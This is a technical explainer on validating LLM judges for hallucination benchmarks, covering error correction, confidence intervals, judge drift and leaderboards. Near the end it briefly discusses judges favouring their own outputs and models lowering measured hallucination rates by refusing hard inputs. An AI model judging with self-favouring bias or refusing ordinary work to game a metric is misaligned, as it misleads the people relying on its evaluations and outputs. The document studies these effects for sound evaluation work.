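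In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented people, companies and places. Any specific answer was a hallucination, so the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only had to separate answers such as "Busu Bobaka is a YouTuber" from refusals such as "I do not have any information". The judge matched the human label on all 200 responses that the researchers checked. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that is low enough for most purposes.

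The same judge did worse on questions about real people and things. This time it was given the reference answer and had to label each response as correct, hallucinated or refused. It agreed with people on 83.3% of 120 responses (kappa 0.750), but with a sample that small, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 76% to 89%. Lu and colleagues deliberately included questions whose answers are ambiguous or change over time, such as who runs a company, so this sample was probably harder than average. They don't report how often two people agreed on these items, so we can't tell whether the judge was worse than a typical annotator or the questions were just hard.

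A third result falls between these two. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to label answers to questions about images. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, so it did not have to interpret the image. Three experts labelled 200 examples with very high agreement (0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators), and the judge matched their consensus on 97% of them.

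That is a strong result, but two thirds of the questions in the full dataset had yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compare with a reference. Hallucinations were also fairly rare, at about 11% of all answers. If the 200 examples had the same mix, a judge that passed everything would have matched the experts on about 89% of them. Kogilathota and colleagues don't report their judge's sensitivity, which would show how much better it did than such a judge.

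Only one of these studies used a formal replacement test, and its task was easy. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about more than 60,000 terms and names that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each response declined to answer. Four annotators labelled 120 responses, and the judge won against all four in the alternative annotator test. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise when a model declines to answer, but it gives no reason to trust the judge to notice a dropped "reportedly" in a news summary, which requires comparing two texts closely.

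### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Running the judge several times on the same outputs tests its consistency without annotators. If its verdicts change, the judge is unreliable, but consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both properties in two small judge models that run locally. A very weak model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

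| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus average human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge, but its scores agreed less with the human scores. Disagreement among the annotators does not explain this, because the correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967. That is unusually high for open-ended answers, perhaps because so many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad.

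A simple way to understand the result is to split each score into parts:

judge's score = human score + constant bias + error specific to the response + random variation

Repeating the judgment reveals only the last part, and averaging the repeats reduces only that part. LLaMA-3-8B had a large constant bias, scoring answers 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 from every score would fix the average but leave the correlation with human scores at 0.275, because the judge was also wrong about which answers were better. In mathematics, the correlation was almost zero (0.026).

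Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that either can stand in for human annotators. The two models' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, more than either did with people's scores, so the models evidently shared some errors. Tiwari tested general quality scores from small, old models, and stronger judges should agree with people much better. But the same reasoning applies to hallucination. A judge that accepts "nearly 3 hours" as a fair paraphrase of 2 hours 45 minutes will probably accept it every time, whether or not annotators do.

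### Testing again after an update

A judge's test result applies only to the model version and prompt tested. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a 2024 blog post announcing a new version of the company's detector, describes a possible early example. Vectara ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as zero-shot judges on RAGTruth and compared the results with published ones that used the same prompt template. Precision and recall had "nearly flipped" for both models, meaning that a judge that flagged too much in one set of results flagged too little in the other.

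Vectara suggests that OpenAI's model updates caused this, but it did not run the old and new versions side by side. Precision and recall would also swap this way if, for instance, one team's scoring code had mixed up the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Vectara sells a detector that competes with LLM judges, so this is best treated as a vendor's observation.

Later studies provide better evidence that model updates matter, though on other tasks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares older and newer versions of models that grade essays. It measures agreement with human grades using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement clearly changed in four of five updates. It rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. All five updates changed how severely the model graded. The models ran on a hosted service,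 so changes to that service could explain part of the difference.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A judge scored proposals, and a pipeline selected the top 30%. When the researchers replaced the judge model, Mistral-Small 3.1, with version 3.2, 59% of the selected proposals changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. The pipeline still produced numbers, so its output format did not show that the judge had stopped distinguishing between most proposals.

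The simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled responses and run every new version of the judge on it before use. Evaluators should compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new judges each get 20 of 200 summaries wrong, with only 8 in common. Both are 90% accurate, yet 24 verdicts have changed, and some kinds of error may have become much more common. Requesting a dated model version, where the provider offers one, also helps prevent the judge from changing without warning.

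The judge can become less accurate even if nobody updates it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and attributes it to changes in what users ask, in the organisation's policies or in the mix of cases. A council's judge that works well on parking notices may do badly when the council starts summarising planning decisions. A fixed test set can't reveal this, so evaluators also need to label a small sample of recent responses periodically.

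Using both sets helps to explain a sudden change in the measured hallucination rate. If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set have changed, the judge is at least part of the cause. If they haven't, the cause is probably a change in the summarizing model or the documents it receives. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing the judge, either swapping in a smaller model or giving the same model a harsher prompt. The second kind of change is easy to overlook because someone who tightens a prompt's wording may not think of it as replacing the judge.

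### When to rely on a judge

| What to check | Reasons to rely on the judge | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Test responses | They are new to the judge and come from the models and sources it will meet | They supplied examples for the prompt or guided its wording |
| Human labels | Three or more people labelled independently and agreed well above chance | One person labelled everything, or people barely agreed |
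| Comparison with people | The judge matches annotators about as well as they match each other | The only evidence is high accuracy on mostly faithful responses |
| Types of error | Sensitivity and specificity are both good enough for the purpose | Nobody has measured how many hallucinations the judge misses |
| Choice of prompt | The evaluator fixed it before the final test | It is the best of several on the same test data |
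| Difficulty | The test included subtle errors like those expected in use | The test only separated answers from refusals, or compared short answers with a reference |
| Shared errors | A careful second review found few hallucinations that the first annotators missed | Reviewers have found many missed hallucinations in the labels |
| Stability | Repeated verdicts match each other and also match people | Repeated verdicts match, but nobody has compared them with human labels |
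| Changes since the test | The model version, prompt and kinds of source are the same | Any of these has changed and nobody has tested the judge again |

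## Reporting hallucination rates and ranking models

Once a council trusts its judge, it will probably want to know how often its summarising model hallucinates. The share of summaries that the judge flags is generally a biased estimate of this rate unless the judge is perfect, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They describe reporting this kind of raw share as common practice.

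### Correcting the flagged share

The first section gave the formula for the share of responses that a judge flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The share of responses that a judge flags as hallucinated equals the true rate only if it wrongly flags as many responses as it misses. When hallucinations are rare, the judge has many faithful responses to flag wrongly and few hallucinated ones to miss, so the flagged share is too high. When hallucinations are common, the flagged share is too low.

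FaithJudge with o3-mini-high had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 86.7% on FaithBench. At these error rates, missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out when about 42% of summaries contain hallucinations. If a model hallucinated in 10% of its summaries, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 20%. Of the 599 summaries used to measure sensitivity and specificity, 66% contained hallucinations and the judge flagged 58%.

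Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. (Lee and colleagues treat correct responses as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.)

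The table shows the correction applied to the FaithJudge leaderboard results that Tamber and colleagues reported in 2025 for two models' summaries of the 72 FaithBench passages.

| Model | Flagged | Flagged share | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | 18 of 72 | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 29 of 72 | 40% | 40% |

GPT-4o's rate hardly changes because it is close to the balance point. The gap between the models grows from 15 points to about 22.

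These rates also depend on the definition of hallucination. The 81.3% sensitivity comes from a test that left out Benign and Questionable summaries. If those count as hallucinated, sensitivity falls to 72.0% and the corrected rates become 20% and 46%.

### When the correction gives a negative rate

If the same judge flags 10% of a model's responses, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.867 − 1) / 0.680, or about −5%, which is impossible. With a specificity of 86.7%, the judge should flag about 13% of responses even if every one is faithful.

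A slightly negative rate in a small sample can be due to chance. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, however, the judge flagged only 1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 139 answers to RAGTruth questions. If its specificity were the same as on FaithBench, it would have been expected to flag at least 18, so its specificity on those answers must be much higher. That makes sense, because Bao and colleagues chose passages for FaithBench that were hard to judge, while RAGTruth has many easy cases.

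A judge's error rates measured on hard cases can't be used to correct results on an easier mix. If the correction gives a negative hallucination rate, rounding it up to zero would hide the problem. An evaluator who uses several kinds of source should measure the judge's errors on each kind, correct each rate separately and then combine the corrected rates.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled set and the responses being evaluated differ only in their proportion of hallucinations, for example if the proportion is five times as high in the labelled set. It fails if the hallucinations in the responses being evaluated are subtler, or the faithful responses easier to recognise, than those in the labelled set.

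### Confidence intervals

The corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty: the limited number of responses judged, and the limited number of human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates (the calibration sample). Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance includes both:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the flagged share, n is the number of responses judged, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The calibration sample has m₀ faithful and m₁ hallucinated responses. J is Youden's J, which equals Se + Sp − 1. Dividing by J² makes the interval much wider for a poor judge.

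With the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected rate of 17% has a 95% interval of 3% to 34%, and GPT-4o's corrected rate of 40% has an interval of 23% to 57%. About seven eighths of the variance in Gemini's corrected rate comes from having only 72 summaries. Judging more summaries would narrow the interval, but even with an unlimited number, the calibration sample would leave an uncertainty of about 6 points either way. The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula treats FaithBench's ten summaries of each passage as independent.

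When hallucinations are rare, most of the calibration uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelled faithful responses reduce it more than labelled hallucinated ones. FaithBench provides 396 hallucinated summaries and 203 faithful ones. For a true rate of 17%, the best split of the same 599 labels would be about 114 hallucinated and 485 faithful, which would cut the 6 points to about 4. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

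A useful report of the first result would therefore be: "The judge flagged 18 of 72 summaries (25%). Corrected for its errors on FaithBench, the rate is 17% (95% interval 3% to 34%), excluding borderline cases." Readers who prefer a different correction can apply it to the raw count.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach is to have people label a random sample of the responses being evaluated and measure how far off the judge's flagged share is on that sample. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023:

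estimated rate = judge's flagged share on the unlabelled responses + (human rate − judge's flagged share) on the labelled sample

For example, suppose a judge flags 17% of 10,000 summaries. In a random sample of 200 other summaries from the same model, it flags 36 (18%), but people find hallucinations in only 22 (11%). The judge overestimates the hallucination rate by 7 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 17% − 7% = 10%. This correction doesn't require calculating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

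A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (flagged share on the unlabelled responses − flagged share on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ is usually between 0 and 1 when the judge is useful, and the evaluator can estimate it from the data.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that for large random samples, PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity correction, and that with the best λ, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. The table applies their variance formulas to an invented case with a true rate of 10%, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 200 random human labels and 10,000 other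 responses.

| Method | 95% uncertainty, in points either way |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity-and-specificity correction | 6.3 |
| PPI | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 3.5 |

Here, ordinary PPI is slightly worse than using the human labels alone. The judge misjudges 11% of responses, but only 10% are hallucinated, so correcting its mistakes adds more noise than its extra verdicts remove. If the true rate were 30%, PPI would beat human labels alone (5.1 points against 6.4). PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the judge less weight.

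PPI's main weakness is that the labelled sample must have the same mix as the responses being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator had instead labelled a set in which half of the summaries were hallucinated. The same judge would flag 45% of that set, 5 points too few. PPI would add those 5 points to the 17% and report 22%, which is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 17%. The sensitivity-and-specificity correction would still give (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10%.

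For a single model in regular use, labeling a random sample of its responses and applying PPI++ seems the better choice. On a leaderboard, this approach would require new labels for every added model, which FaithJudge's developers wanted to avoid. The older correction can use the same labels for many models if the judge makes similar errors on all of them.

### When the judge treats models differently

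A judge may make different errors on different models. For example, it could raise more false alarms on a model that paraphrases heavily than on one that stays close to the source's wording.

In this invented example, the evaluator measures the judge's errors on model A and uses them to correct both models' rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 15% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
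| Judge's specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Flagged share | 24% | 29% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 20% | 27% |
| Rate corrected with the model's own error rates | 20% | 15% |

B is the better model but looks worse, and the shared correction widens the false gap from 5 points to 7. Dividing by J enlarges any difference, real or false, and the effect is larger when the judge is worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds this problem in practice. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows J for each model's answers.

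| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. In one subject, applying the same correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. These judges graded exam answers, and a good hallucination judge should have a higher J than most of those in the table. Still, the result shows that evaluators can't assume a judge's errors are the same for every model.

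Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before using the same correction for them all, and reporting the difference in J with its confidence interval. The interval must include zero to justify a shared correction, but that doesn't prove the correction is safe to share, because a small sample could miss a real difference. A judge can also have the same J on two models but make different errors, for example if it has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on one and the reverse on the other.

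Checking every model requires more labels, which reduces the number that sharing saves. A reasonable compromise for a leaderboard is to label a small sample of outputs from a few very different models, including the newest, and to avoid ranking close competitors if the judge's errors clearly vary from model to model.

When two models respond to the same sources, the evaluator should also calculate a confidence interval directly for the difference between their hallucination rates. Fiedler does this with the bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing the questions at random and keeping both models' answers to each question together. This pairing removes much of the variation that arises because some sources are hard for every model.

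### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara launched its *Hallucination Leaderboard* in 2023. Each model summarised about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia, with a median length of about 217 words. Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then classified each summary. HHEM is a fine-tuned detector, so the leaderboard has never depended on an LLM judge. In August 2025, the leaderboard used HHEM-2.1.

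By then, the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. Vectara introduced the current version in late 2025, which uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Each summary can be at most 20% as long as the article.

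The method is otherwise much the same. Vectara's commercial HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to dev.co, the detector is now HHEM-2.3 and the most recent update was in May 2026.

Rates rose sharply with the new articles. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. These figures are now old, and they are not comparable with rates from the earlier version because the articles, prompt and detector all changed.

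With so many articles, the sampling error for a rate of 3.3% is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The detector's errors could matter far more. HHEM can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.3% of that model's summaries, but it could have missed many real hallucinations. Vectara's announcement doesn't give the commercial detector's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the rates for its errors.

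The older open version gives some reason for concern, because its published scores on FaithBench imply that it caught only about 8% of the Unwanted summaries when it judged whole summaries. But that test was especially hard for HHEM, because Bao and colleagues had used HHEM to help choose the passages. The commercial version may also be much better.

### FaithJudge's leaderboard

FaithJudge's leaderboard uses o3-mini-high as its only judge. A model's overall hallucination rate is the share of its 511 responses, one per source, that the judge flags as hallucinated or invalid. A response is invalid if, for example, it doesn't really summarise the article. The table shows four models from Tamber and colleagues' 2025 results.

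| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Answers (139) | Business descriptions (150) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 | 28.4% |

A later list on Tamber and colleagues' poster ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with a hallucination rate of 6.26%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, with 6.65%. The difference is two responses out of 511.

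GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the newer GPT-4o by only five responses. Two models with the same true rate of about 15% could easily differ by 4 points on 511 responses. The six models ranked fifth to tenth in the 2025 results all fall between 14.9% and 17.0%, so their order means little.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Llama-3.1 8B had no more flagged FaithBench summaries than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it came last of the 12 models in the published table, mainly because the judge flagged 77 of its 150 business descriptions. The summary columns are more relevant than the overall rate for someone who only needs summaries.

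To test FaithJudge's ranking, Tamber and colleagues ordered the ten models in FaithBench by how many of their summaries had received any hallucination label from annotators. Compared with this order, FaithJudge's ranking reversed 6 pairs of models and the older HHEM leaderboard's reversed 16.

The ten models form 45 pairs. FaithJudge ordered 39 of these pairs (87%) as the annotators did, and the older leaderboard ordered 29 (64%) that way. A random order would get about half the pairs right, and would get 29 or more right roughly one time in seven. This test is therefore fairly good evidence that FaithJudge could rank these ten models, but little evidence that the older leaderboard could.

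The test favours FaithJudge somewhat, because its prompt included human annotations of the other summaries of the same passages. The older leaderboard was also designed to rank models on a broader set of articles than FaithBench's hard cases. The human ranking is uncertain too, since each model has only 75 summaries and the order changes depending on whether Unwanted, Benign or Questionable labels count. Some of the inversions are probably between nearly tied models.

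### Several judges or one

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard run by Google and its data-science site Kaggle, began in December 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Models answer 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each judge decides whether each response is fully supported by the document, and a model's score is the percentage of supported responses, averaged across the three judges.

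Averaging the judges' percentages reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but the result still contains the average of their errors. In Jacovi and colleagues' test of the chosen prompts, the judges missed 45% of hallucinated responses on average and wrongly flagged 11% of faithful ones. At those rates, a true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about four. With GPT-4o as the only judge, it would shrink to about five.

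In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced the current version, which keeps the same requests and general approach but replaces the judges and revises the prompt. The researchers chose the judges by their macro F1 on 320 labelled responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 scored highest. The percentages below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Prompt version | Hallucinated responses caught | Faithful responses wrongly flagged |
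|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 29% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% |

The newer judges are clearly better, but still make many errors. If a score were the average of the last two judges' verdicts, a model that never hallucinated would get about 78%, and one that hallucinated in every response would get about 42%. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the Grounding ranking with 74.2%, close to the score for a model that never hallucinated, while o3 scored 36.2%, below the score for one that always did. o3's score may be this low partly because the judges disqualified some of its responses as unhelpful. But the judges probably also make different errors on different models, as in Fiedler's experiment.

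The leaderboard reports a 95% interval of ±2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Sampling error with 1,719 requests would alone produce an interval about that wide, so the reported interval evidently leaves out uncertainty about the judges.

Several judges can also vote on each response, so the majority can overrule one judge's mistake. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Tamber and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, presumably because judges tend to make mistakes on the same responses. All the judges in this table used FaithJudge's prompt.

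| Test set | o3-mini-high alone | Majority of o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| RAGTruth answers | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 84.9% | 88.0% |
| FaithBench summaries, all labels | 77.6% | 79.1% |

The majority vote had the higher balanced accuracy on three of the four sets, with an average gain of about one point. In another test, on FaithBench's Unwanted and consistent summaries, a majority vote of Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o reached 80.7%, better than any of the three alone. Adding o3-mini-high to the vote gave 80.2%, well below the 84.0% o3-mini-high reached alone. Voting seems to work best when the judges are about equally good, and weak judges can outvote a strong one.

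Tamber and colleagues use one judge to save money, which seems reasonable given these results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also uses one judge for its general knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times, and a mixed panel with o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking. Those answers are short and the judge has a reference to compare them with, so this is weak evidence about judging long responses to a document.

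### Judges that favour their own outputs

A single judge may be unfair when it is also one of the models being ranked. It might rate its own style more highly or miss mistakes that it would make itself, and either would raise its score.

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own model's outputs 3.23% higher on average. The effect isn't obvious in every comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first on the public half of the requests, where the other two judges ranked it fourth, but it ranked itself fourth on the private half.

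Google's models took the top three places on that first leaderboard, but self-preference is unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-4o also ranked the same three Gemini models highest on the public half and two of them highest on the private half.

In a small test, Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's 511 responses. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Flagged by o3-mini-high | Flagged by Gemini | Flagged by Llama |
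|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. Gemini put o3-mini-high narrowly ahead of itself, and the other two judges put Gemini first.

However, ranks can miss a small self-preference, and the judges differ greatly in strictness, so it also helps to compare how each judge's flags are divided among the three models. Llama's responses received 40% of the flags raised by Llama itself, 48% of those raised by o3-mini-high and 55% of those raised by Gemini. Llama may therefore have been somewhat lenient towards itself, or worse at distinguishing between the models. The same comparison shows no clear sign that o3-mini-high or Gemini favoured its own responses.

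With only three models and no human labels for these responses, the test can't rule out a moderate bias. A better test would check whether each judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between its own responses and other models' responses. If a leaderboard can use only one judge, the simplest precaution is to choose a model that isn't being ranked, preferably from a company with no close competitor in the ranking.

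### What a low hallucination rate leaves out

A program that copied the first paragraph of every article would never hallucinate. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat response quality as a largely separate question. Vectara's 20% length limit prevents a model from copying a whole article, but not from copying a few sentences. Vectara also reports average summary length, which helps identify models that keep their rates down by writing very short summaries. Measuring how much of each summary matches the source word for word would help identify copying.

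Refusals can also lower the hallucination rate. In a hypothetical example, a model summarises 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 60 summaries, a rate of 6%. A more cautious version refuses the 100 hardest articles, which had led to 30 of those 60 hallucinated summaries. It now hallucinates in 30 of 900 summaries, or 3.3%, although it is no better at summarising the articles it accepts. It also produces fewer faithful summaries (870 instead of 940).

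Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles a model summarises, and reports the answer rate separately. At launch, its charts of the top models excluded any model that answered less than 95% of the time. FaithJudge's leaderboard counts invalid responses as hallucinated, which stops models from gaining by avoiding the task but mixes hallucination with failure to answer. A refusal may be the best response to an unreadable source, but not to an ordinary news article. Reporting the number of faithful, hallucinated and refused responses would let readers decide how to count refusals.

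Some responses are faithful but too vague to help. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". FACTS Grounding counts such responses as inaccurate. In the benchmark's first version, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

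That filter catches only the worst cases, because all three judges had to agree to disqualify a response. The judges also weren't very good at this task, with macro F1 scores between 55 and 61 on 450 labelled responses.

Another part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which tests answers to questions about images, shows how much usefulness can affect a ranking. Judges check whether an answer covers the essential facts and, separately, whether it contradicts anything known about the image. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of answers without a contradiction (65.1%, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). But Gemini covered the essential facts more often and ranked first when answers had to pass both checks, with 46.9% against GPT-5 mini's 41.5%.
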